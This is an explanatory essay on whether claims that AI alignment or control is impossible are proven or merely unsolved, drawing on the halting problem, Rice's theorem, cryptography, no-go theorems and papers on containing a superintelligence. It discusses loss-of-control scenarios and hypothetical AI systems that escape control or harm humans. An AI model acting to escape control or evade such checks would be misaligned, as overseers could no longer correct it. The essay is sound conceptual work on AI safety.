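# Impossible or Not Yet Solved? Judging Impossibility Claims About AI Safety Problems

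## What "impossible" can mean

An impossibility claim about AI safety holds that some problem in making AI systems safe has no solution. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI, distinguished two meanings of "impossible" in *On Doing the Impossible*, a 2008 essay on the site Read the Sequences. The word can mean that a mathematical proof rules something out, given certain axioms, or it can mean "I can't see any way to do that." Yudkowsky had once called a number of problems impossible, including understanding intelligence precisely, and he conceded that he had only ever meant the word in the second sense.

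He contrasts this with the perpetual motion machine. People understand gears well enough to prove that no collection of gears obeying known physics will make one. Nobody understood intelligence that well. Someone who looks for a solution in a field he does not understand will usually find none, and can easily mistake his own ignorance for a sign that none exists.

Most of the disputed claims concern alignment or control. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including in situations it was not trained on. The control problem is, roughly, how to keep highly capable AI systems safe and correctable. Both problems are usually hardest when the system is a superintelligence, an AI much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work.

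Authors define control differently. *On Controllability of AI*, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020), argues that advanced AI can't be fully controlled. It collects more than thirty definitions of the control problem and related problems, then defines the problem as how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, by Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), objects that much writing on "loss of control" never defines control. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people might stay in control of what they care about without directly controlling any AI, and might lose control to an AI far below superintelligence. So an argument that nobody could constrain a superintelligence bears directly on Yampolskiy's problem, but a further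 argument is needed to show that people would lose control in Chin's sense.

A proof that alignment is impossible may not by itself show that control is impossible. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a system perfectly aligned with its developers would remain controllable, but outside safety measures might also control an unaligned one. Whether they could control a very capable unaligned system is disputed.

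### Five claims behind one word

"Impossible" has more senses than Yudkowsky's two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten "cannot" sentences, all apparently true, but for different reasons. Nothing can travel faster than light, because of a law of nature. Nobody can get from London to New York in under an hour, because nobody has built planes that fast. Fred cannot be the killer, because the evidence rules him out. A speaker can accept "cannot" in one of these senses while rejecting it in another. Five senses matter for AI safety, and a single chore can illustrate them all.

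*P vs NP*, the Clay Mathematics Institute's introduction to a famous question about computing, gives the example of a housing officer who must fill a dormitory's hundred places from four hundred applicants. The Dean has supplied a list of incompatible pairs of students, and the hundred chosen must not include both students from any listed pair.

Suppose each student belongs to one of 99 clubs, and the Dean's list contains every pair of students from the same club. Choosing a hundred students with no pair on the list is then logically impossible, however clever the method or powerful the computer, because any hundred students must include two from the same club. This depends on the list, though. If there are 100 clubs of four students each, and the list contains no other pairs, the officer can simply pick one student from each club.

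A request can be physically impossible without containing a contradiction. Suppose the Dean wants an office on the far side of the Earth to approve the choice, and wants its answer within a hundredth of a second. Even in a straight line through the planet, light takes more than eight hundredths of a second to get there and back. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality*, something is physically possible if it is logically consistent with the laws of physics, as a train travelling at 150 miles per hour is. The Dean's request is inconsistent with those laws as we understand them, so it could be met only if our physics were mistaken.

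"Impossible" can also mean that a task would take too much computation. There are about 10^96 ways to choose a hundred students from four hundred, more than the number of atoms in the known universe, and the Clay Mathematics Institute points out that no future civilization could hope to check them all. But checking every combination is only one method. The institute adds that the difficulty "may only reflect the lack of ingenuity of your programmer," and nobody has proved that problems of this kind are as hard as they look. Anyone who says a problem takes too much computation should therefore specify whether that is true of the method at hand or of every method.

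A result from October 2026 shows how much that detail matters. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a 1999 conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced AI-generated refutations on 26 October, but that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on puzzles with more than 10^10000 variables. Nobody could write down a puzzle that large, so the faster algorithm makes no practical difference.

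A problem can also be impossible to solve by a deadline. If the students arrive on Friday and the officer's best method takes three weeks, the officer can't fill the dormitory in time, although a good selection may exist. The officer could change that by hiring help, or the Dean could by moving the date, without either discovering anything new. In AI safety, the same distinction is between solvable in principle (some solution exists, whether or not anyone will find it) and solvable in time (people will find and use one before they build the system that needs it). In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky thought it more likely that the problem of building a friendly AI was solvable but that nobody would get around to solving it in time.

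Finally, "impossible" may mean only that the officer has tried for a week and knows no method. This describes what she knows, and a colleague with a better idea could truthfully say the opposite. There might be a selection she has overlooked, or there might be 99 clubs and a two-line proof of impossibility that she has overlooked. The LessWrong wiki warns against treating such a report as a fact about the list: "A blank map does not correspond to a blank territory." In a later essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky mentioned a similar case, the feeling that a problem is too difficult for any human being. This sounds like a bigger claim, but without a measure of the difficulty it usually rests on the same evidence.

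The difference between costly and impossible already matters in AI policy. The 2026 International AI Safety Report defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition and bases its whole scheme for responding to such incidents on the distinction between the two cases, since an emergency team can still act when regaining control is costly but possible.

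### One example against a universal claim

The claims "a solution exists" and "no solution exists" have different logical forms, so they need different evidence. If S(x) means "x meets the requirement", the first claim is ∃x S(x) (at least one x meets the requirement), and the second is ∀x ¬S(x) (every x fails to meet it).

One example proves the existence claim and refutes the denial. If the officer produces a hundred names, a coworker can check all 4,950 pairs among them against the Dean's list in an afternoon. But a thousand rejected selections do not prove that no valid one exists, because about 10^96 remain untried. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* makes the same point about unicorns: failing to see one in a particular place does not rule out finding one elsewhere.

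A complete list of failures would prove impossibility, but the proof also requires knowing that the list is complete, which the failures themselves can't show. In the dormitory example, arithmetic shows it, since the number of selections is finite. Nobody has a list of all possible AI designs. In the passage Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky calls "you cannot" an enormously strong statement because it generalizes over every approach that anyone has ever thought of or ever will. "It only takes a single counterexample to falsify a universal quantifier," he writes, with heavier-than-air flight among his examples. Supporting such a statement requires an argument that also covers untried cases, as the argument from the 99 clubs does.

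The asymmetry helps optimists, who need just one success, but it helps them less in AI safety because the requirement usually contains a universal claim of its own. A safe design has to behave acceptably in every situation the requirement covers, so the optimist's claim is ∃x ∀s B(x, s): there is a design x that behaves acceptably in every situation s. Producing a candidate does not prove this. A system that has behaved well in ten thousand tests might fail in the next situation, and no quick check against a list can rule that out. The pessimist's claim becomes ∀x ∃s ¬B(x, s): every design x fails in some situation s. One observed failure rules out only that design. A finite record of tests and failures can settle neither claim as stated.

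### Why "open" is a third status

An open problem is one for which nobody has either a solution or a proof that none exists. Whether a solution exists is a matter of fact, and for a precisely stated problem the answer is yes or no. Calling the problem open describes only what people have managed to prove, so "open" is not a point between "possible" and "impossible" that moves toward "impossible" the longer the problem goes unsolved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an extreme case, the continuum hypothesis, which is a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. On a common view, either it or its negation is a necessary truth, yet for all anyone knows there is no way to find out which.

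A problem also stays open until someone solves it, even if people are nearly certain how it will turn out. The Clay Mathematics Institute uses the dormitory example to introduce P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most of the interest is in the negative answer, P ≠ NP, which is itself an impossibility claim because it means that no fast method exists for some of these problems. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson is 96% confident that P ≠ NP, but in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) he rightly still treats the question as unproved.

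Open problems of the same kind can also be resolved in opposite ways. Early in October 2026, the Exponential Time Hypothesis was an unproved claim that no method of a certain speed exists. VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, was also unproved. It says that no circuit of modest size built from additions and multiplications can compute a quantity called the permanent of a matrix. By the end of November, AI systems had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and proved VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it to 96% after the proof. These were sensible adjustments to his degree of belief, but P ≠ NP remained unproved throughout.

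Yampolskiy writes that a problem could be solvable, unsolvable, undecidable or partially solvable, and that "we currently don't know the status of the AI control problem" with any confidence. In the same paper, he argues that the problem is unsolvable. The two claims are consistent if the first describes what was known before his argument. But the case for unsolvability then depends entirely on that argument, because the absence of any proof that control is possible, which he also stresses, only leaves the problem open.

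### What a problem statement has to fix

All of this assumes a definite problem, and "align a superintelligence" is not one yet. In *What are your impossible problems?*, Raemon (2025) recommends asking what exactly is impossible about a task, and finds that the task is often just very hard. For a safety problem, no one can answer that question until the person making the claim specifies the requirement, the systems covered, the failure rate tolerated, and the time and resources allowed.

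The dormitory example shows how much each one matters. With 99 clubs the task is impossible, but if the Dean relaxes the requirement and accepts one incompatible pair, the officer can take one student from each club and add anyone else. Coverage matters as much. No method can fill the dormitory for every list the Dean might write, because the 99-club list is one of them. But if no student is incompatible with more than three others, the officer can always succeed by choosing any student, crossing off the incompatible ones, and repeating. Each round uses up at most four students, so four hundred students will last for a hundred rounds. Even where no perfect method exists, there could be one that fails on only one list in a hundred, depending on how often the Dean writes awkward lists. Time matters too, because a method that takes three weeks can't meet a Friday deadline.

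Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy, two well-known pessimists about superintelligence, fill in the four parts quite differently. Yudkowsky's version comes from his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which is AI whose broad abilities match or exceed a person's.

| | *AGI Ruin* | Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The AI carries out one pivotal, superhuman engineering task without killing more than a billion people | Humanity stays safely in control while benefiting from the AI |
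| Systems covered | An AI powerful enough for that task, built by any method that works | The worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself |
| Failure rate tolerated | Anything under 50% | Zero |
| Time and resources | Techniques available in practice, one critical try, and a race against other developers | No research deadline, but only one chance at the worst case |

Yudkowsky's requirement is far weaker than the usual meaning of alignment: "[I]f there are any survivors, you solved alignment." He still thinks people are not on course to meet it, but he says outright that he is not calling anything impossible in principle. With a hundred years and unlimited retries, he expects that people would work out which ideas succeed. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he thinks they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. The whole difficulty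 therefore lies in the last row of the table, because his answer changes with the time and resources available while the other three parts stay the same.

For Yampolskiy, the failure rate matters most. Where the survival of humanity is at stake, he writes, "there is no such thing as partial safety." A design that was ready in time and able to do the engineering task, but had a 10% chance of killing everyone, would comfortably pass Yudkowsky's test and fail Yampolskiy's. Each man could therefore be right or wrong that his own version of the problem will go unsolved, and the success of one argument would not settle the other.

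If the systems covered and the resources stay the same, a proof that nobody can meet a loose requirement also rules out every stricter version of it, and a method that meets a strict requirement also meets every looser version. Neither inference works in reverse. For example, a proof that no one can guarantee safety in every case doesn't show that no one can get the risk below one in a thousand.

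## How an impossibility proof works and what it leaves open

An impossibility proof rules out even untried methods by finding something that all of them would have in common. In the dormitory example, that was a pair of students from the same club. The saying that you can't prove a negative is simply untrue in mathematics, as Gusfield (2024) points out in *Yes You Can Prove a Negative!*

Such a proof has four parts. The requirement is what a solution would have to achieve, such as a hundred students with no incompatible pair. The methods are the ways of achieving it that the proof covers, in this case every possible selection. The assumptions describe the situation, in this case that the Dean's list is accurate and nobody else can apply. The derivation is the reasoning that leads from these to a contradiction. If the derivation contains a mistake, it proves nothing. Even a correct derivation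 may not apply to someone's actual problem, because they might accept a weaker requirement, have a method that the proof doesn't cover, or work in conditions where an assumption is false.

In 1837, for example, Pierre Wantzel proved that no procedure using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge can trisect every angle, or divide it into three equal parts. In *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible?*, Lipton (2009) notes that adding two marks to the ruler, or using a piece of string, makes it possible. Someone who has neither can still get as close to a third as they like by repeated halving, since 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. And some angles, such as a right angle, are easy to trisect exactly with Wantzel's own tools. His theorem rules out only an exact method that works for every angle with those tools, so it doesn't show that a carpenter can't cut a corner into three.

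### The halting problem

The best-known impossibility proof in computing is about whether programs halt. A program is a list of instructions that, when run on some input, either stops at some point ("halts") or runs forever. "Subtract one until you reach zero, then stop" halts on every positive whole number, and "add one until you reach zero, then stop" halts on none. Other programs are harder to judge. For example, a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first that isn't the sum of two primes halts only if Goldbach's 1742 conjecture, that no such number exists, is false.

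Running a program is not a reliable way to find out whether it halts. If it stops, you have the answer, but if it is still running after a year, it might still stop later. In a lecture, *A Century of Controversy over the Foundations of Mathematics*, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin describes the problem as knowing when to give up. A solution to the halting problem would be a single program, here called Checker, that takes any program and any input and, in a finite time, always correctly outputs "halts" or "runs forever".

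No such program exists. The standard proof, which Hamkins and Nenu (2024) set out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, has five steps:

1. A program is a piece of text, so one program can take another as its input. A program can even take its own text as input, just as a word processor can open a file containing its own code.
2. Suppose that Checker exists.
3. A programmer could then use it to write another program, Contrary. Contrary takes the text of any program p and uses Checker to find out whether p halts when its input is its own text. If Checker's output is "halts", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the output is "runs forever", Contrary stops at once.
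4. Now run Contrary on its own text. If Checker's output is "halts", Contrary loops forever, so the output was wrong. If Checker's output is "runs forever", Contrary stops, so the output was wrong again.
5. Checker is therefore wrong about at least one case, which contradicts the supposition that it is always right.

Contrary halts on p exactly when p does not halt on p. If p is Contrary itself, then Contrary halts on Contrary exactly when it does not halt on Contrary.

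The proof doesn't depend on how Checker works, so it covers even methods nobody has thought of. Checker could be ten lines long, or a superintelligence could have written it. Hamkins and Nenu note that the same argument works for essentially any definition of computation.

Textbooks usually credit the result to Alan Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu found neither the halting problem nor this argument in it. Turing designed his machines to run forever. He proved that no program can decide whether any given program will ever print a given symbol, which is an equivalent problem. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958.

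The theorem has the form ∀c ∃p, meaning that every checker c fails on some program p. Which program that is can depend on the checker, and no single program defeats them all. For any one program and input, the right answer is either "halts" or "runs forever", so a trivial checker that always gives that answer is right about that case. People may not know which answer is right, but the theorem does not rule out finding out.

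Programmers can prove that many programs will stop. Lipton gives the example of a program whose only loops repeat a fixed number of times. For less obvious loops, a common approach is to find a whole number that drops with every round and can't go below zero. In the countdown program, this is the number being counted down. Byron Cook of Microsoft worked on TERMINATOR, a system that looks for programs that could hang the operating system, and Lipton reported in 2009 that it had had good success. Any such tool must fail on some programs. An engineer can often rewrite a program that the tool can't handle, but a checker for all programs would have to handle each one as written.

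Changing the requirement can remove the impossibility. For example, running a program for a million steps shows whether it halts within a million steps. Changing an assumption can also remove the impossibility, though with less benefit. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't apply to a real computer, which has a fixed amount. If a real computer receives no new input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself forever, so in principle an observer could wait until it either stops or repeats. But a computer with one gigabyte of memory has about 2^(8 billion) possible states, and nobody could wait long enough for this method to be useful.

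### Secrecy with a smaller guarantee

Cryptographers got around a theorem by accepting a weaker requirement. Claude Shannon developed a mathematical theory of secret messages at Bell Labs and published it in 1949. *Shannon's Theory of Secrecy Systems*, a university course text, dates his internal memorandum on the theory to September 1945. In the basic case, a sender and a receiver share a secret key K. The sender uses it to turn a message M into a coded text E, and the receiver uses it to recover M. An eavesdropper sees only E.

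Shannon required perfect secrecy, meaning that P(M | E) = P(M) for every message M and every coded text E. An eavesdropper who thought a message 30% likely before intercepting the text should still think it 30% likely afterwards, however much computing power she has.

The smallest example is a yes-or-no message with a coin toss as the key. If the coin lands heads, the sender writes 1 for yes and 0 for no, and if it lands tails, the sender swaps them. An eavesdropper who sees a 1 learns nothing about the answer. But if the sender uses the same toss for a second message, the eavesdropper can see whether the two answers match, so each new answer needs a new toss.

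Shannon proved that in any perfectly secret system, the key must be at least as uncertain as the message. In symbols, H(K) ≥ H(M), where K is the key, M is the message, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possibility and the sum covers all of them. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a choice among 2^n equally likely messages has n bits.

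Counting shows why. Take any coded text that the eavesdropper might intercept. Every message must remain possible, so for each message there must be a key that turns it into that text. No two messages can use the same key to produce it, because the receiver couldn't tell which one the sender meant. So there are at least as many keys as messages. The general proof fits on one line:

H(M) = H(M|E) ≤ H(M,K|E) = H(K|E) + H(M|K,E) = H(K|E) ≤ H(K)

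Here H(M|E) is the uncertainty about the message that remains for someone who has seen E. The first equality is perfect secrecy. The term H(M|K,E) is zero because the receiver, who has both the key and the coded text, can determine the message with certainty. The two inequalities hold because two things together are at least as uncertain as either one alone, and because extra information does not increase uncertainty on average.

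The one-time pad, a system from the 1920s, achieves perfect secrecy by combining each message with a random key of the same length. In *New Directions in Cryptography*, Diffie and Hellman (1976) called it provably secure but impractical for most purposes. Before sending a gigabyte in secret, the sender must get a gigabyte of key to the receiver by courier or some other safe route. They also noted that n users form (n² − n)/2 pairs, any of which might want to talk privately. A million users form about 500 billion pairs, too many to arrange keys for in advance.

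Diffie and Hellman changed the requirement from unconditional to computational security. In their terms, a system is unconditionally secure if it resists an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power, as Shannon's definition requires, and computationally secure if breaking it is possible but would take too much computation. In the public-key systems they proposed, each user publishes a key for encoding and keeps a separate key for decoding secret, so strangers can write to each other privately without first exchanging a secret. Anyone could in theory work out the secret key from the public one, but in their example this might take 10^100 instructions.

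This did not refute Shannon, because the eavesdropper in a computationally secure system still has enough information to determine the message and lacks only the time. Most users can accept that, but they are relying on a conjecture instead of a proof. Nobody has proved that the secret key can't be computed quickly, and a proof that ruled out every fast method would also prove P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem. Weakening the requirement also did not solve the problem by itself. Diffie and Hellman suggested some techniques for public-key systems but described the problem as "still largely open."

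A proof that a code is secure is an impossibility proof, because it claims to show that no attacker can break the code, and it can fail in the same ways as other impossibility proofs. Lipton gives the example of a quantum system for exchanging keys that Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard proposed in 1984. Its security was supposed to follow from the laws of quantum mechanics, without any conjecture about computation. But some light sources that should emit one photon at a time sometimes emit several, and an attacker can exploit the extra ones. Lipton says the flaw was in the proof's assumptions about what an attacker could do. A proof that some AI system can't cause harm could fail in the same way.

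### Von Neumann and the hidden assumption

The physicist and mathematician John von Neumann published a proof in a 1932 book whose assumptions have been much harder to judge. Quantum mechanics generally predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. Some physicists wondered whether the results only looked random, like those of a coin toss, which anyone could predict if they knew exactly how the coin had left the hand. Physicists call the unknown details that would fix the results "hidden variables". Von Neumann derived from four assumptions that no hidden variables could underlie quantum mechanics. He concluded that for them to exist, the present theory "would have to be objectively false."

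Grete Hermann, a German philosopher and physicist, published an objection in 1935, but few people noticed it. In 1952 David Bohm published a working hidden-variable theory. Even so, Jauch and Piron wrote in 1963 that there was no more chance of introducing hidden variables than there had been thirty years earlier.

The physicist Bell (1966), in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*, singled out one of von Neumann's assumptions about averages. In quantum mechanics, the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even for two quantities that cannot be measured together. Von Neumann required the same of the hypothetical states in which hidden variables fix every result. But in such a state a measurement has only one possible result, which is also its average, so the results themselves must add up.

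No state with fixed results can satisfy the assumption. In suitable units, measuring an electron's spin along one axis gives +1 or −1, and so does measuring it along another axis at right angles. Measuring the quantity that quantum mechanics treats as the sum of the two gives +√2 or −√2. But two numbers that are each +1 or −1 can only add up to −2, 0 or 2. Hidden variables are therefore impossible if the assumption holds.

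Bell saw no reason to assume that the values add up in individual states. Measuring the sum of the two spins takes a separate experiment, with the magnet turned in a third direction, so the result isn't found by measuring each spin and adding. Only the averages over many states need to add up, and they can do so even when the individual results don't. For example, if the sum is +√2 in half the states and −√2 in the other half, its average is zero, which matches the total of the two spins' averages when each of those is zero. Bell backed this up with a simple hidden-variable model of spin that reproduces the quantum predictions. He wrote that von Neumann's formal proof "does not justify his informal conclusion".

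Scholars still dispute whether von Neumann really made this mistake, in a debate that *Hidden Variables* (2024) describes as almost a hundred years old. Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, argues that Bell misread von Neumann. On Bub's reading, the rule about averages defines what it means to add two quantities that nobody can measure together, so it can't be an unreasonable assumption. The proof then excludes only theories that keep the standard quantum representation of physical quantities, which Bohm's theory does not. Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, agrees, and adds that leading physicists of the 1950s understood this limit when they discussed Bohm. But Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, reply that another of the four assumptions already defines the sum, which would make the rule about averages a substantive assumption that von Neumann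 failed to question.

None of them thinks the proof excludes Bohm's theory, but they disagree about what von Neumann believed he had excluded. Whichever side is right about von Neumann, the theorem alone did not justify treating the whole question of hidden variables as closed.

Physicists call results of this kind no-go theorems. According to *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026), a no-go theorem shows that a set of assumptions conflicts with a theory's predictions, so at least one assumption must be dropped. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, stresses that the theorem does not settle which one. He thinks people pay too little attention to the choice of mathematics. In 1967, for example, Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that, under five stated conditions, the symmetries of space and time can combine only trivially with the "internal" symmetries that relate different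 kinds of particles. Most physicists working on the idea gave up. Within a few years, three groups with other aims had combined the two kinds nontrivially, in what is now called supersymmetry. Coleman and Mandula had assumed ordinary algebra without listing it among their five conditions, and the three groups had unknowingly used a more general kind.

Dardashti concludes that a no-go theorem is at first best understood as a "go theorem", a guide to what one might change to reach the goal. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023) gives an example from economics. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings into a group ranking meets all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Researchers who treated those conditions as adjustable found new approaches.

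This is good advice when someone has had to choose mathematics to represent the world. It is less helpful with the halting problem, since programs are already mathematical objects and the result has held under the alternative definitions of computation proposed over ninety years. Arguments about AI safety are usually more like the physics cases, because somebody has to decide which mathematical object represents "an AI" and which property represents "safe".

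### Is there a general test?

We have no general test for whether a problem is impossible or merely unsolved. An older disagreement was about whether every problem can be either solved or proved impossible. In an 1872 lecture, the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond said that scientists did not know the answers to certain questions, including how matter gives rise to consciousness, and never would (*ignoramus et ignorabimus*). He had arguments for this, but no proof of the kind described here.

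The mathematician David Hilbert rejected this attitude, at least for mathematics. In an address in Paris in 1900, he said he was convinced that mathematicians can settle every definite problem, either by solving it or by proving that it has no solution. In mathematics, he said, there is no *ignorabimus*. On this view, Wantzel's proof settled the trisection problem as completely as a construction would have.

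In 1928 Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed the *Entscheidungsproblem* ("decision problem"), which was to find a mechanical procedure that would determine, for any statement in a certain formal language, whether it is provable. Such a procedure would be close to a general test of whether a problem can be solved. A mathematician could enter "this problem has a solution" and "this problem has no solution", and find out which of them, if either, can be proved from given axioms.

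Alonzo Church and Turing independently proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. The halting problem gives a short modern version of the argument. Suppose we have axioms that are strong enough to describe how programs run and that prove nothing false about programs. If a program halts, a complete record of its run proves that it does. If it never halts, the axioms cannot prove that it halts, because they prove nothing false. So the statement "this program halts" is provable exactly when it is true, and a procedure that could decide provability would be a Checker.

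A similar argument proves a version of a result that Kurt Gödel had already proved in a different way in 1931. Suppose the axioms could prove, for every program, either that it halts or that it never does. A computer could then go through all possible proofs, shortest first, until it found a proof of one or the other. That would also be a Checker, which cannot exist, so some programs never halt even though the axioms cannot prove it.

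A perfect general test is therefore impossible. But this theorem also has a demanding requirement, that a single procedure handle every statement and always finish. Mathematicians regularly settle individual statements without such a procedure. A computer can also search for a proof of any given statement and, with enough time, will find one if it exists. If no proof exists, the search may run forever, and no general rule can determine when to stop it.

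Du Bois-Reymond claimed to know of particular questions that nobody would ever answer. Gödel's result does not prove him right either, because a statement that one set of axioms can't settle may be provable from a stronger set. The result counts more against Hilbert's confidence, since no single set of axioms of this kind can settle every question about programs.

Proving something impossible requires a precise definition of what is being ruled out. In 1900, Hilbert's tenth problem asked for a procedure to decide whether any given polynomial equation, such as x² + y² = 3, has a solution in whole numbers. Nobody could have proved then that no such procedure exists, because nobody had defined "procedure" precisely enough. *Martin Davis* (2025), an overview of Davis's work, recounts how Church, Gödel, Kleene, Turing and the logician Emil Post developed the necessary theory in the 1930s. Davis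 took up the tenth problem in his 1950 doctoral dissertation, and Yuri Matiyasevich completed the impossibility proof in 1970. Particular equations can still be easy to decide, and it takes only a few minutes to show by hand that x² + y² = 3 has no whole-number solution.

In 1900, Hilbert could specify what he wanted a procedure for his tenth problem to do, but researchers still disagree about what "aligned" and "controlled" should mean. Without agreed definitions, even a perfect test for mathematical statements would have no definite statement to check. So Gödel's and Turing's theorems do not explain why nobody has settled whether alignment and control are solvable, and they give no reason to think that nobody ever will.

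### Questions to ask of a claimed proof

A reader should first ask whether there is a proof at all. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) list more than forty results that they consider important for AI. Their own table marks several as unproved, including "unexplainability" and Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It marks the proof that AI is uncontrollable as not rigorous, and as holding "under degenerate conditions". Where there does seem to be a proof, these questions help to establish what it rules out:

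- What exactly is the requirement, and who needs it? Words like "every", "always" and "guarantee" often carry the whole result. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that theorems about the limits of deduction deny "100%-guarantees" for security, which leaves open how small a risk people could achieve. The purpose matters as well. Bell later became famous for a theorem of his own, which rules out a class of explanations for quantum experiments. According to *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective* (2015), some theorems of this type have no force when the question is whether people can build an ordinary device that reproduces the same statistics.
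- Which methods does the proof cover, and why should anyone believe that there are no others? Lipton complains that people often answer this from anecdote or personal experience. He recommends looking hardest at whatever lies outside the covered class.
- Which assumptions does the derivation need, including any that nobody wrote down? One way to find out is to drop them one at a time and see where the reasoning breaks. Another is to try the argument on a very small case, as Bell did with a single spin.
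- Does the argument prove too much? If someone infers from the halting problem that nobody can ever verify what a program will do, the same reasoning would rule out termination proofs that already exist. A counterexample like this shows that something is wrong even before anyone finds the error.
- Who has checked the derivation? A computer can do this if someone writes the proof in a suitable formal language, but it checks only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the problem they care about.
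- If the theorem doesn't apply, what will people do instead? The blog post *what good are impossibility results* quotes a remark that system developers who meet an impossibility proof often settle for a solution that works with "sufficiently high probability". That may be reasonable, but they then have to say what probability is high enough and how they intend to reach it. Until someone has a method that does, the weaker problem is open too.

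## Theorems about checking whether an AI is safe

AI systems run as computer programs, so theorems about programs apply to them. An obvious goal is a safety checker, a program that takes the code of any AI system and correctly reports whether that system will ever do something forbidden. The previous section showed that no program can correctly report whether any given program will halt. Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, extends this result to almost every other question about what programs do.

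Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) state the theorem in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*: "any non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable." Undecidable means that no single algorithm gives the right answer for every program. A property is semantic if it depends only on what the program does, not on how its code is written. It is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one does not. "Prints the letter X at some point" is a non-trivial semantic property, and so is "never produces harmful output" once someone has defined harmful output. "Is under a hundred lines long" is not semantic, and can be decided by counting the lines.

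The proof turns a checker for any such property into a checker for halting. Suppose a program could always tell whether another program will ever print an X. To find out whether program p halts on some input, write a new program that runs p on that input without showing its output, and then prints an X. The new program prints an X exactly when p halts, so the X-checker would solve the halting problem. For any other property, replace "prints an X" with the behaviour of some program that has the property. (If a program that does nothing forever already has it, use one that lacks it.)

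### A checker for harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this reasoning to harm in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), which appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021. They suppose there is a function Harm(R, D) that determines whether running program R on input D would harm humans. A second function, Control(R, D), lets R run only if Harm(R, D) returns no.

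The proof then uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program T and input I, runs T on I in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then calls HarmHumans(). HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts on I. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such function exists.

The derivation is correct, but its requirement for containment is stricter than the title suggests. The paper defines a machine as containable if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. An operator who never runs anything prevents all harm but fails this test. The paper proves that containment is impossible if it must never block a harmless action.

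To get from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence, the proof also assumes that a superintelligence can simulate any program on any input, and that the language it is written in includes HarmHumans(). The conclusion follows if the machine will carry out any program it is given, including one that calls HarmHumans(). HaltHarm is itself one fixed program, and only its input varies. But the ability to simulate every program isn't enough. A computer could simulate whatever program a user types in and show the result on a screen, but have no code of its own that calls HarmHumans(), so it would never execute that routine, whatever the input. Whether a real superintelligence would resemble this machine or the first one depends on its design.

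Alfonseca and colleagues consider restricting the programs, which is how engineers already prove things about software for tasks such as train scheduling. They reject this for superintelligence because such a machine would be written in a language that can express any computation, would have powerful sensors, and would take the state of the world as its input. The point about language is weak, since the countdown program from the previous section could be written in any such language and is easy to prove things about. The point about the world is stronger, because a proof that a machine won't harm people needs a definition of harm and assumptions about how the world will respond to the machine's actions. But the theorem doesn't support this point, because it treats harm as just a labeled routine.

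### Catching violations and confirming compliance

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) reuses the HaltHarm construction and asks what a checker could do instead. In his setting, an AI assistant writes small programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. The rule is "never open the safe", where opening the safe is one specified operation. The gatekeeper must back every decision with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

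The certificate for a violation can be a step number. If someone claims that a program opens the safe at step 4,012, the gatekeeper can run it for 4,012 steps and check. The gatekeeper will eventually catch any violation by running the program and waiting.

By contrast, some safe programs have no certificate of compliance. If they all had one, the gatekeeper could run a program while searching through all possible certificates of its safety. Either the run would reveal harm or the search would find a certificate, so the two together would make a perfect harm-checker, which is impossible. Many safe programs do have certificates, and one that contains no instruction to open the safe is easy to certify.

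Pérez-Acle proves that when a category is defined by visible behaviour, evidence can confirm every program in it only if, for each one, some finite record of events settles that it belongs, whatever it does afterwards. For example, a finite record can show that a program has opened the safe, but it can't show that a program will never open the safe, because the program might do so at the next step.

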